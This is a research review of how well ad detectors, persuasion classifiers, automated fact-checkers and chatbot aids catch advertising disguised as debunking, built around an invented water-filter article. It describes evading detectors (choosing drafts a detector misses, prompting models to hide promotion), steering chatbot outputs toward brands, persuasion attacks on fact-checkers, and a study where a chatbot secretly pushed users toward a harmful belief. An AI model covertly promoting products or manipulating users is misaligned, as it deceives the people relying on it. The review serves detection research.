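Touché, a series of public competitions on argument analysis, used the Webis data in 2025. *Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams entered the detection task. The teams could train their detectors on the 2024 dataset, and the organisers tested them on 6,748 new answers, 2,055 of which contained an advertisement.

They ranked the detectors by F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

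F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only if both are high. These are five of the results:

| Team and detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JU-NLP, DeBERTa | 78.8% | 75.8% | 0.773 |
| Git Gud, DeBERTa | 98.3% | 47.3% | 0.639 |
| TeamCMU, DeBERTa | 94.5% | 47.9% | 0.636 |
| JU-NLP, MPNet | 30.5% | 100% | 0.467 |
| Pirate Passau, Llama 3.1 | 50% | below 0.1% | 0.001 |

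DeBERTa and MPNet are small language models that the teams trained to detect advertisements in answers. The MPNet detector in the table seems to have flagged almost every answer, since its precision equals the share of test answers that contain advertisements. Its F1 of 0.467 is therefore a useful baseline, because flagging every answer would give the same score.

Llama 3.1 is the only general-purpose chatbot model in the table. Team Pirate Passau showed it some examples and asked it to classify each answer. It flagged two of the 6,748 answers, one of which was an advertisement. This very poor result comes from one set of prompts and a model that is now old, so it is weak evidence of how a current model would perform.

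*IU-NLP at Touché* (Dutta, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's paper, reports F1 scores of 0.99 to 1.00 for the team's detectors, presumably on answers from the older dataset. The best detector's F1 fell to 0.773 on the new test answers, which contained advertisements by a wider range of language models. The organisers' detector, trained on other answers from the new dataset, reached 95.3 percent precision and 97.9 percent recall on the same test. The new advertisements were therefore detectable, but mainly by a detector trained on similar ones.

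Advertisers could also run drafts through a public detector and keep the versions it is least likely to catch. TeamCMU, which also entered the task of writing advertisements, had a model choose versions this way using the team's own detector. The detector found 66 percent of other teams' advertisements but only 22.5 percent of TeamCMU's.

Kiesel and colleagues also read some of the mistakes that the organisers' detector made on the teams' advertisements. It missed some ads for products nearly identical to the subject of the question, such as a PlayStation 4 console in an answer about playing online with a PS4. It missed others that spread the selling points through the whole answer. The text it wrongly flagged often contained bold text or headings, the verb "consider" or very positive wording.

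Fennmoor's article matches both descriptions of what the detector missed, since a filter is an obvious thing to mention in an article about tap water and the case for buying one runs through the whole text. The detector might also wrongly flag an honest fact-check with "Myth" and "Fact" in bold as advertising. This is only a guess, because the competition's texts were chatbot answers to commercial questions.

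The competition's second edition, which Touché presented in September 2026, also asks participants to mark the exact words of an advertisement and to rewrite the answer without it.

### When the advertiser changes style

Heineking and colleagues tested what happens when advertisers change their style to avoid detection. They classified advertisements in two ways:

- **Overt or covert.** An overt advertisement draws attention to the product, for example with very positive language. A covert one might mention it as one option among several.
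- **Rational or emotional.** A rational advertisement lists features such as price or battery life. An emotional one appeals to feelings such as joy, pride or fear.

The combinations give four styles. For the covert and rational style, the researchers instructed language models to give rational reasons for the product but to "hide the fact that you are promoting something". They took the 1,904 answers with advertisements from the dataset's test portion and had language models rewrite each advertisement in all four styles. They kept the question, the original answer and the product the same, so any difference in detection came from how the advertisement was written.

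They trained seven detectors on the original advertisements. Three read sentences in pairs and predict whether the second would normally follow the first in an answer without advertising. Two label each token (a word or part of a word) as belonging to the product, the advertiser, other advertising text or none of these. The last two, a random forest and a support vector machine (SVM), are much simpler and classify each sentence using only the words in it.

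The table shows the share of advertisements that each detector found. The first column of figures is for the original advertisements, and the others are for the four styles as written by newer models, such as GPT-5 mini.

| Detector | Original | Overt, emotional | Overt, rational | Covert, emotional | Covert, rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, tokens | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
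| BERT, tokens | 98.3% | 99.1% | 97.3% | 92.6% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT, sentence pairs | 97.7% | 99.2% | 94.2% | 90.2% | 80.8% |
| MPNet, sentence pairs | 92.6% | 94.9% | 80.9% | 74.3% | 59.2% |
| MiniLM, sentence pairs | 93.8% | 93.2% | 80.5% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| Random forest | 91.4% | 71.1% | 67.4% | 43.1% | 43.0% |
| SVM | 81.2% | 72.4% | 62.7% | 55.2% | 50.8% |

The ModernBERT token detector was the only one that stayed accurate throughout. In its worst case, it missed 22 of 1,904 advertisements, compared with three of the original ones. The BERT token detector also did fairly well. The others did much worse on covert advertisements, and the random forest's recall fell by more than half.

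The SVM's precision on the original advertisements was also only 47 percent, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 40 percent of the 4,316 answers without advertising. The ModernBERT token detector wrongly flagged about 0.2 percent.

Covert advertisements were harder to detect than overt ones in all 28 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 26. Emotional advertisements were significantly easier to detect than rational ones in 20 of 28, perhaps because a model needs extra vocabulary to create an emotional story.

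In all these tests, a language model inserted the advertisement into a finished answer, but a chatbot could also favour a product while writing the answer. *AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that raises the probability of a brand's name once the model has begun to write it, and then lets the effect fade. Heineking and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested detectors on answers produced under an advertiser's influence.

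### Why a refutation is a different problem

The four styles are different ways to praise a product, and none involves refuting a myth. A disguised fact-check, by contrast, persuades mostly by criticising a belief. Only the last of the seven sentences in Fennmoor's article mentions the pitcher.

The ModernBERT token detector might well catch that sentence, since it names a brand and gives a selling point. But it would probably miss sentence 4, "Myth: water within legal limits needs no filter", which misleads the reader more than the sales pitch does, because sentence 4 contains no product, advertiser or praise.

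An ad blocker that removed only the last sentence could make things worse. Readers would still see the claim that everyone needs a filter, but they would lose the brand name, their best clue to who is behind the article. Removing the mention of the bottle from the coffee answer works because the rest of that answer came from a chatbot with no stake in the bottle, whereas Fennmoor's copywriter wrote the whole article to sell filters.

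Advertising disguised as debunking is also difficult for detectors that compare neighbouring sentences. They check for a sentence that doesn't fit with the one beside it, and inserted advertisements often don't fit. In "Tap water myths, debunked", each sentence leads naturally to the next, so there is no such mismatch to detect.

A War on Fakes article would be even harder to detect. The token detectors learned to label products, advertisers and the text that promotes them, and a denial that Russia bombed a railway station contains none of these.

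The covert and rational style is closest to Fennmoor's approach because it gives reasons and hides its purpose, and six of the seven detectors did worst on it. An ad written as a refutation might be even harder to detect, or it might be easy, because myths and warnings follow a recognizable pattern. But a detector that learned this pattern would also flag honest debunkings. Tests on the Webis dataset can't reveal that mistake because its creators didn't set out to include honest debunkings.

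Researchers could test this fairly easily with Heineking and colleagues' method. They would add refutation as a fifth style, keep the same products and questions, and include honest corrections of the same myths among the texts without advertising.

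## Do tests of propaganda detection and automated fact-checking cover this case?

Existing tests cover only parts of this case. Propaganda detectors look for persuasive wording rather than products, so they might catch a War on Fakes article that an advertising detector would miss. But they could also flag an honest debunking that uses plenty of persuasive wording, or miss persuasion disguised as debunking if its tone is calm. Fact-checking programs look for false claims, so they could miss a disguised article that is mostly true.

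### How researchers label persuasion

Much of the research on propaganda detection uses data from SemEval, a series of competitions for software that analyses language. Annotators read news articles, mark each stretch of text, of any length, that uses a persuasion technique, and name the technique. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the list of techniques grew from 18 in 2019 to 23 in the 2023 competition. The paper's own collection of Bulgarian and Polish parliamentary debates and Russian Telegram posts uses 25, in the same six groups.

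About 40 annotators worked on the 2023 data, according to *Towards Detecting Persuasion on Social Media* (2025). Competitors received 26,663 paragraphs in six languages, each containing no persuasion technique, one or several, as one team reports in *KInITVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3* (2023).

The table explains the six groups and suggests where annotators might find them in Fennmoor's "Tap water myths, debunked".

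| Group | What the text does | Examples | In Fennmoor's article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | Targets a person or organisation instead of the argument | Name-calling, casting doubt, guilt by association | Sentence 6, on "people who tell you your water is fine" |
| Justification | Supports a statement with an explanation or appeal | Appeals to authority, fear or popularity | Sentence 1 (fear); sentence 5 (the "official health goal") |
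| Simplification | Makes a cause, a consequence or a choice look too simple | False dilemma, causal oversimplification | Perhaps sentence 7, with a pitcher as the only answer |
| Distraction | Draws attention away from the topic | Straw man, whataboutism, red herring | Nothing obvious |
| Call | Urges the reader to act or think in some way, without an argument | Slogans, conversation killers | Perhaps sentence 7 |
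| Manipulative wording | Uses emotional, exaggerated or confusing language | Loaded language, exaggeration, repetition | Sentence 1 ("everywhere", "hurt your family") |

The last column is guesswork, and real annotators might well disagree with it. Sentence 4, on water within legal limits, calls a disputed judgment a myth, which doesn't clearly fit any technique on the list.

The list also has no entry for leaving out a relevant fact. Annotators mark words on the page, so they couldn't mark Fennmoor's failure to suggest a water test. Even vague writing gave the annotators trouble because, as Piskorski and colleagues explain, a reader has to notice that clarity is missing rather than that persuasion is present.

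These lists describe rhetoric in the news, which is not necessarily false. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) compares the 23 techniques with its own list of 48 misinformation strategies and finds a full or partial counterpart for 20 of them. It attributes the differences partly to misinformation often degrading or faking evidence as well.

The 2023 competition also had a genre task, but the only labels were opinion, objective reporting and satire, according to *SheffieldVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3* (2023). A competitor would have had to give Fennmoor's article and an independent fact-check each one of these labels.

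### How the scoring works

When a model has to mark the spans of text that use a technique, researchers usually give partial credit for overlap. Suppose annotators label "don't be fooled by people who tell you your water is fine" as casting doubt, and a model gives the same label to only "don't be fooled". Everything the model marked is correct, so its precision is 100 percent. But it found only three of the 12 words, so its recall is 25 percent and its F1 is 0.4. The real measure counts characters rather than words. A span labeled with the wrong technique gets no credit.

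When a test covers many persuasion techniques, researchers can either pool all the decisions before calculating F1 (micro-F1) or calculate F1 for each technique and take the average (macro-F1). Micro-F1 favours models that are good at recognizing the common techniques. Loaded language made up 22 percent of the instances in the 2023 training data, doubt 13 percent and appeals to authority only 3 percent, according to *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation* (2024). A model could therefore get a good micro-F1 while being poor at recognizing appeals to authority, which are common in debunkings.

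### How well models find the techniques

At first, general-purpose models detected propaganda poorly. In *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?*, Jose and Greenstadt (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on six common techniques in news articles. They compared the models with a system trained for the SemEval 2020 competition and based on RoBERTa, a small language model. With the best prompts, GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.16 and Claude 3 Opus had 0.14, while the RoBERTa system had 0.67.

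This comparison may have been unfair to the chatbots, which apparently had to find the spans of propaganda themselves. The RoBERTa figures seem to come from the competition's classification task. *Unmasking Propaganda* (Creanga, Lihor and Dinu, 2026) explains that models in that task received spans that annotators had already marked and only had to name the technique.

Two studies from 2026 report higher scores for newer models, but on easier tasks. Creanga and colleagues gave models whole articles and asked which of 14 techniques appeared anywhere in them. *ProBel*, by Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, asked models whether a single sentence contained any of 23 techniques.

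| Study | Task | Prompted models (F1) | Fine-tuned model (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jose and Greenstadt | Find six techniques in news articles | GPT-4: 0.16; Claude 3 Opus: 0.14 | RoBERTa: 0.67 |
| Creanga and colleagues | List the techniques in an article | Gemini Flash 2.5: 0.64 | DeBERTa: 0.63 |
| Kmainasi and colleagues | Say whether an English sentence contains any technique | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.67; GPT-5: 0.66 | Qwen2.5-7B: 0.74 |

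Random guessing would score 0.47 in the last row, so Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 had some ability. But the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.68 even without fine-tuning. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may do better.

The rise from 0.16 to 0.67 is weak evidence of progress because the tasks are so different. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) raised their detector's F1 from 0.30 to 0.82 by having it judge whole sentences instead of marking phrases.

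Annotators also disagree about the right answers. For the 2019 dataset, their agreement on phrases and the techniques used in them was initially between 0.24 and 0.28, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to between 0.39 and 0.74 after a third annotator helped settle the differences. For the English part of ProBel, agreement was 0.535. Some of a model's apparent mistakes may therefore be defensible, and Jose and Greenstadt suggest some "false positives" could be techniques the annotators missed.

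Casting doubt and appealing to authority are especially hard to detect. In the test by Creanga and colleagues, Gemini Flash 2.5 had an F1 of 0.94 for loaded language but only 0.56 for doubt and 0.33 for appeals to authority. No model scored above 0.59 for doubt or 0.43 for authority. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt dropped doubt from their analysis because their detector agreed too little with human annotators. These techniques matter most for telling honest debunkings from disguised ones, since both cast doubt on claims and cite authorities.

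Asking for explanations can also make a model flag too many techniques. When Creanga and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 only to list the techniques in an article, its recall was 71 percent and its precision 54 percent. When they also asked it to explain each one, recall rose to 95 percent but precision fell to 37 percent. A reader who asks a chatbot to explain how an article tries to persuade them may get a long list for almost any article.

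### Could a detector flag the honest article and pass the disguised one?

Here are two invented passages about tap water. An independent fact-checker writes the first:

"A video with two million views tells parents that boiling removes lead from tap water. The EPA says it doesn't. The man behind the video has given dangerous health advice before, and a family that follows this tip could go on drinking lead."

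Fennmoor writes the other, and a magazine prints it without a label:

"Readers sometimes ask whether water within legal limits needs a filter. Those limits reflect cost as well as health, and the health goal for lead is zero. A certified pitcher can reduce lead, and Fennmoor makes one."

The fact-checker cites an authority, casts doubt on a person, appeals to fear and uses the loaded word "dangerous", all of which may be justified. Fennmoor's copywriter uses hardly any of these techniques, but leads readers toward a purchase without suggesting that they test their water. A detector that counts persuasion techniques would flag the fact-checker's text but not Fennmoor's. Under ProBel's rule, a sentence is "propagandistic" if it contains even one technique, so annotators might also give several of the fact-checker's sentences that label.

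Nobody seems to have tested this argument by running a detector on pairs like this. There is some evidence for each half of the argument, and some against.

Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva ran a detector on three collections of genuine debunks, and it found persuasion techniques in all three. *PCoT* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for credible texts in general. Five models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, were asked to identify which of six groups of techniques each text used. On average, they found at least one group in 92 percent of disinformation texts and 72 percent of credible texts.

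Suppose 100 of 300 texts are disinformation, about the proportion in the two datasets built for the study. The models would find persuasion in 92 of these and in 144 of the 200 credible texts. If a program treated all 236 of those texts as disinformation, it would be right about only 92, or 39 percent.

The type of technique is more informative. The models found justification, the group that includes appeals to authority, about as often in credible texts as in disinformation. Attacks on reputation, simplification, distraction and manipulative wording were more closely associated with disinformation. Citing the EPA would therefore probably not make the fact-check above look like disinformation, but criticising the man behind the video might, because casting doubt counts as an attack on reputation.

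The same study's main result, however, is evidence against the argument. Each model first analysed a text's persuasion techniques, then used that analysis to decide whether the text was disinformation. This raised the average F1 from 0.711 to 0.815 across five datasets, and from 0.721 to 0.838 on the study's two new datasets. Both new datasets contain work by honest debunkers. MultiDis, a collection of nearly 2,000 articles on European and global topics, drew partly on fact-checking organisations. In EUDisinfo, the credible articles are ones that the EUvsDisinfo project cites to refute pro-Kremlin claims.

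So a model can detect persuasion in a text without classifying the text as disinformation. The published scores don't show how often the models mistook a debunking for disinformation, because the scores combine debunkings with ordinary credible articles. The datasets cover topics such as the war in Ukraine, migration and health. They don't single out commercial persuasion, although their definition of disinformation includes misleading information spread "for profit".

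A calm disguised text may also go unrecognized. Modzelewski and colleagues found that F1 for detecting disinformation averaged 0.85 on texts in which the models had detected persuasion, but only 0.39 on the rest. Part of this gap arises because F1 falls when the target is rare, even if the model is equally skilled. In the example of 300 texts, only eight of the 64 without detected persuasion are disinformation. The researchers also suggest a more worrying explanation, that a false statement in plain language gives a model little to detect.

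### Subtle persuasion

Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, tested calm persuasion more directly. They built Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 persuasive texts in six languages. Four language models produced the texts from news articles, diplomats' posts on X and arguments on Reddit. Some texts are paraphrases, some are rewrites with subtler or stronger persuasion, and some were written freely from a one-sentence summary.

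The researchers then asked four models whether each text was persuasive, mixing in equal numbers of non-persuasive ones. These are the F1 scores for the English texts based on news articles:

| Detector | Human-written | Subtler version | Stronger version | Written freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
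| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Across all the English texts, scores were about 20 percent lower for the subtle versions than for the human originals, and about 5 percent higher for the stronger ones. The pattern was the same in the other five languages.

Half the texts are persuasive, so a program that flagged every text as persuasive would score 0.67. None of the four models beat that score on the subtle news texts, and none clearly beat it on the Reddit arguments, even for the human-written versions.

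The subtle texts contained more plain statements and used "might" more often, which is roughly how a careful fact-checker writes, and how Fennmoor's copywriter writes in the calm passage above. They were still persuasive, too. Two annotators checked a sample of 400 generated texts and judged that almost 98 percent were persuasive and followed the instructions for their type. But the researchers didn't measure whether the subtle versions changed anyone's mind, and if they persuade fewer people, failing to detect them does less harm.

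The texts did not have to be debunkings, and they averaged only about 80 words. A detector has more chances to find signs of persuasion in a full article. A correct detection also shows only that someone is trying to persuade the reader, which is equally true of an honest debunker.

### Learning the style of unreliable websites

Another approach is to sort texts by genre rather than by technique. Seidlmayer, Galke and Förstner (2025), in *Four Shades of Life Sciences*, collected 2,603 health texts on 14 topics from 17 sources and divided them into four classes:

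- **scientific**, from journals in the PubMed Central archive;
- **vernacular**, meaning popular health writing from publishers such as WebMD, Harvard Health Publishing and *Men's Health*;
- **alternative scientific**, mostly from journals of homeopathy and complementary medicine;
- **disinformative**, from websites that experts have identified as sources of false health information.

Trained classifiers separated these very well. The best, a version of BioBERT (a small model trained on biomedical text), had an F1 of 0.986. A much simpler classifier, based only on which words a text contains, reached 0.97. In a separate test on three new topics, including climate change, BioBERT's F1 was 0.89 overall and 0.83 for the disinformative class.

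But the researchers labeled each article by its website without checking the article itself. An accurate article on a disinformative site therefore counts as disinformation, and the classifier may partly have learned to recognize the style of a few publishers. Testing on unfamiliar topics doesn't rule this out, because those articles came from the same websites. Seidlmayer and colleagues recommend testing on entirely different sources.

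Fennmoor's article appears in an ordinary home magazine and is written in the style of one. The classifier would probably call it vernacular, since that class includes consumer magazines and texts that mention products by brand name. That would describe its style reasonably well, but the classes don't distinguish independent articles from ones a company paid for.

An honest debunking might do worse, since the word-based classifier counted "researchers" and "doctors" as signs of disinformation, presumably because unreliable sites mention them to sound credible. Honest health reporters often use these words too. Other words in their articles may outweigh these two, but nobody has reported how the classifier treats fact-checks.

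The dataset contains persuasion by sellers. Its disinformative sources include the websites of Joseph Mercola, who has received four warning letters from the US Food and Drug Administration about false claims for products. The researchers recorded each website's reputation but did not label who stood to gain from each article.

### When every sentence is true

Automated fact-checkers avoid the problem of style by checking whether claims are true. A typical program splits a text into claims, searches for evidence on each one and gives a verdict. This would work well on much of what War on Fakes publishes. With the right sources, a program could refute the statement that the Russian army wasn't using Tochka missiles, or catch the GFCN's false figure about Romania.

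It works less well on Fennmoor. The original seven-sentence article makes about five claims that a program could try to check:

| Claim | Likely verdict |
|---|---|
| Boiling does not remove lead | True |
| Legal limits take cost into account | True of most enforceable limits |
| The official health goal for lead is zero | True |
| Fennmoor's pitcher is certified to reduce lead | True, let us suppose |
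| It is a myth that water within legal limits needs no filter | Disputed |

A program that scored the article by its share of supported claims would give it 80 percent. That score would not reflect that the article leaves out the advice to test the water first, or that its claims together suggest every household should buy a pitcher.

Seidlmayer and colleagues make this point about disinformation in general, arguing that a statement often becomes misleading only in its context and that a program can't detect an omission by examining statements one at a time. That is true of the usual method, but a program could also write down what the article implies ("every home needs a filter") and check that, or compare the article with independent advice and list what the article leaves out. The CDC's advice on water filters would help with both. None of the fact-checking tests below scores a model on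 either task.

Most of these tests also allow only two verdicts, which is a problem for disputed claims. In *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025) sorted professional fact-checkers' ratings into "true" and "false", counting mixtures of the two and "unproven" claims as false. If a fact-checker rated "water within legal limits needs no filter" unproven, this scheme would turn the rating into "false", which is the verdict Fennmoor wants. The opposite claim, that all such water needs a filter, would also be false. A model trained or scored on such labels cannot answer that people disagree about how much a small risk matters.

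### Trusting whatever looks like a fact-check

One task in the same study rewards models for repeating a fact-check's verdict, which would be the wrong behavior to reward if the task used disguised fact-checks. Fontana and colleagues gave models a claim and a professional fact-checker's article about it, then asked for a verdict. The correct answer was always the one in the article. The models did well, and repeating the verdict is appropriate for articles by AFP or PolitiFact. But a model that treats a War on Fakes article the same way will repeat its verdict too, and the test includes no false fact-checks that would reveal this mistake.

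When the models had to search for evidence themselves, they struggled to confirm true claims, and access to Google and Wikipedia didn't help much. The models were all open, with at most 70 billion parameters, so current models may do much better. If the weakness persists, models would struggle to confirm accurate corrections such as Fennmoor's sentence about boiling water.

The study is unusual in giving models some information about the source. It provided the date of each claim and, for about 70 percent of the claims, the name of whoever made it. The researchers reasoned that claims from unreliable sources are more likely to be false. A name can be a clue to a commercial interest, but only if the model has information about what the person or company sells.

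Persuasive wording can also affect the fact-checking program. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that small models judged claims less accurately after persuasive rewording, even when they had the correct evidence. The tests used short claims that Wikipedia can settle and models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the largest models. It does suggest that good evidence doesn't fully protect a program from persuasive wording, so Fennmoor's article might influence a program that is checking it.

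### Misinformation that is expensive to check

Even a program that could check everything would need time and money. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a fact-checker's effort AI-written misinformation could use up. They asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for 5,880 misleading articles on 60 topics, though the models refused some of the requests. For half the articles, the models invented a story, and for the other half, they rewrote a factual article to make it misleading.

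An AI judge scored each article from 1 to 5 on five features that a fact-checker might consider when deciding what to examine:

1. how many specific, checkable claims it makes;
2. how much harm it could do if people believed it;
3. how authoritative its sources look;
4. how closely it resembles real journalism;
5. how much effort it would take to verify.

The judge worked from appearance alone, and a separate AI agent with web access then checked the claims. On average, an article cost 1.45 US cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, about 12 times as much. The ratio ranged from under 4 to 169, depending mainly on the price of the writing model.

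The rewritten articles are the closest to Fennmoor's. The researchers used seven methods to get models to write them. With four of these methods, most of what the misleading articles said was still true. The agent found support for 72 to 83 percent of their claims, compared with about 96 percent in the factual originals. For the method whose rewrites lost the least factual support overall, Huang and colleagues conclude that a checker would have to compare the article directly with its source to detect the manipulation.

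These four sets of rewrites also looked more authoritative and easier to verify than the invented stories produced by the same methods. A fact-checker who sorts articles by appearance might therefore give them less time than they need. Fennmoor's article could lead to the same mistake, because a checker can confirm the statement about boiling in a minute and may see no reason to check the rest.

Fennmoor's article would be harder to expose in one respect, because there is no factual original to compare it with, so a checker would have to know what a good article on water filters contains. The VEX-Bench articles were misleading by design and covered subjects such as health, politics and finance. But the researchers did not ask for sales pitches or debunkings, so their figures don't measure the cost of checking a disguised fact-check.

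### What the tests leave out

All these tests focus on the text and provide little information about who is behind it. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya et al., 2024) distinguishes signals in the content, such as persuasion techniques, from signals in its context, such as the website's reputation. It also stresses that credibility is broader than truth, so a text can lack credibility without being false. Few of the 175 papers it reviews examine several kinds of signal together. Detecting a disguised fact-check requires this combination, because the wording may seem innocent until the reader knows who paid for it.

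The advertising datasets do identify the advertiser, but they weren't designed to include honest debunkings. Among the tests of propaganda detection and fact-checking, the two datasets from *PCoT* come closest to providing them, as the table shows.

| Test | What it labels | Records who paid? | Genuine fact-checks as negatives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval 2023 | Persuasion techniques in news paragraphs | No | Not as a separate category |
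| ProBel | Persuasion techniques in news sentences and social media posts | No | Not as a separate category |
| *PCoT*, MultiDis data | Articles as credible or disinformation | No | Yes, fact-checking organisations are among the sources |
| *PCoT*, EUDisinfo data | Articles as credible or pro-Kremlin disinformation | No | Yes, the credible articles refute the claims |
| Persuaficial | Short texts as persuasive or not | No | No |
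| Four Shades of Life Sciences | Health texts by genre, according to website | No | No, but it includes reliable health writing |
| VEX-Bench | How misleading articles look to a fact-checker, and whether their claims have support | No | No |
| Fontana and colleagues | Claims as true or false | No, but often names who made the claim | No, fact-checks serve as evidence |
| Leite and colleagues | Short claims as true or false | No | No |

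## Does an AI assistant help a reader notice?

An AI assistant can help a reader notice who stands to gain from an article, but mainly if the reader asks about the source. Readers often want something else, such as a summary or an answer to a practical question, and the assistant's response can omit the sponsor's name. Several experiments have studied people who judge content with a model's help, but none of those described here used a disguised fact-check. They show how readers respond to an assistant's verdicts and warnings, but not whether an assistant would expose Fennmoor.

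### How the sponsor's name gets lost

Suppose the home magazine had printed "Advertisement by Fennmoor" above "Tap water myths, debunked", as the law requires. Whether a chatbot's user learns that the article is an advertisement depends on how they use the chatbot.

One reader pastes in the article and asks, "Can I trust this?" The question is partly about the article's source, so the model has a reason to look for it. Even if the reader copied only the text below the label, the last sentence still names Fennmoor's pitcher.

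Another reader asks for a two-sentence summary. The model might write, "Boiling doesn't remove lead from tap water. Even water within legal limits can contain some lead, so the article recommends a certified filter pitcher." The summary is fair, but it omits the label and the brand name, which can easily look like minor details, so the reader gets Fennmoor's conclusion without either clue to its source.

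Someone else never opens the article and asks a chatbot whether to buy a water filter. The chatbot searches the web and may retrieve only the passage that best matches the question, probably the one about legal limits. It combines this passage with material from other pages and adds a link to the magazine. The link makes a claim by Fennmoor's copywriter look like the magazine's own.

Chatbots often leave out their sources unless asked for them. AI Productivity describes a study of how chatbots use news from outlets such as the Canadian broadcasters CBC and CTV. By default, Gemini credited its sources 6 percent of the time. When researchers asked for sources, Gemini named the outlet 95 percent of the time, Claude 97 percent, ChatGPT 86 percent and Grok 74 percent. Local News Initiative's *Researchers document AI firms' pilfering of news sites* (2026) quotes what seems to be the same study,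 which calls the omission a "design choice".

Naming the outlet would give a newspaper credit for its reporting, but Fennmoor's readers need to know who paid the outlet. The chatbot also may not link to the original page. Columbia Journalism Review's *We compared eight AI search engines* found that some of these tools cited copies of news articles instead of the originals, and a copy may lack the original's label.

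### Fact-checks written by a model

An early experiment found that AI fact-checks can make people worse at discerning true headlines from false ones. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 people in the United States 40 real political headlines, half of them true and half false. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. A control group saw only the headlines. A second group also saw fact-checks by people, a third saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and a fourth could click a button to reveal ChatGPT's fact-checks.

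The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines people believe minus the share of false ones they believe. Someone who believes 60 percent of the true headlines and 35 percent of the false ones has a discernment of 25 points. A reader who becomes suspicious of everything will believe fewer false headlines but won't gain any discernment.

Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, but ChatGPT's didn't raise it. Compared with the control group, discernment was 4.5 points lower when people always saw ChatGPT's fact-checks and 0.3 points lower when they were optional, and neither difference was statistically significant.

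ChatGPT correctly labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false. But it confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, labeled four of them false and gave uncertain answers about the other 13. Confirming true headlines mattered a great deal because the human fact-checks worked mainly by raising belief in them, by about 16 points.

People followed ChatGPT's mistakes on particular headlines, so general distrust doesn't seem to have been the problem. Their belief in true headlines that it called false fell by 12.8 points, and their belief in false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points. When unsure, ChatGPT often used phrases like "It is possible that", which people may have read as partial endorsement.

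DeVerna and colleagues told participants when ChatGPT had written a fact-check but didn't tell them who had written the human ones, so some of the gap between the two may reflect attitudes to AI. ChatGPT 3.5 is also long out of date, and a current model would probably confirm many more true headlines. Readers may well still tend to follow a model's errors, even if newer models make fewer of them.

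For Fennmoor's article, a model that repeated the "myth" verdict on water within legal limits could mislead readers in the same way.

### When a model explains why a post is sponsored

Explanations from a model can make people more likely to call a post sponsored, but it is less clear whether they make people more accurate. In *Closing the Loop*, Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues (2023) asked 11 volunteers to label the captions of 200 Instagram posts as sponsored or not. Some volunteers saw only the captions. Others also saw a short explanation from GPT-3.5 and the words it marked as most revealing, such as a brand name or a link to a shopping platform. Four volunteers labelled the posts both ways.

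| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Posts labelled as sponsored | 54.6% | 59.8% |
| Posts where the majority agreed with GPT-3.5's label | 85.5% | 90.5% |
| The same, among the four people who did both | 78.5% | 87.0% |

The explanations also increased the share of posts on which everyone in a group agreed, by 8 percentage points. Seven of the eight volunteers who saw explanations said they felt more confident.

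Bertaglia and colleagues warn that agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a group can consistently make the same mistake. They had no definitive answers about which of the 200 posts were sponsored. Labels from an earlier exercise with law students suggested that about 65 percent of them were, so the extra "sponsored" labels may have been correct.

But GPT-3.5 also leaned heavily toward answering "sponsored". The researchers had told it to favour that answer when in doubt, so that it would find more hidden advertisements. Its scores in a separate test on 1,283 posts imply that it found about 90 percent of the sponsored posts but also flagged about 48 percent of the others. If only one post in ten were sponsored, a model with those rates would wrongly flag about five posts for every sponsored post it found. Volunteers who followed its explanations may have adopted some of this bias.

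A similar tool could help with "Tap water myths, debunked" by highlighting the brand name in the last sentence. All eight volunteers who saw explanations found the highlighted words useful, but only three found the model's reasoning useful. But no single word reveals the article's main trick, which is to call a disputed judgment a myth. The model would have to explain that in a sentence or two, and readers would have to follow the explanation.

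### Warnings about manipulation

The most encouraging recent result comes from an experiment in which a chatbot tried to mislead people. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface, DISARM, that marks manipulative passages in a chatbot's messages. It names the tactic, such as flattery or an appeal to authority, and explains how the tactic might influence the user and what hidden aim it could serve.

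In a test of DISARM, 488 people in the United States sought advice from a chatbot that was secretly pushing them toward a harmful belief. Each person rated their agreement with that belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Those without DISARM moved an average of 15.3 points toward the chatbot's position, while those with it moved 3.3 points, 78 percent less.

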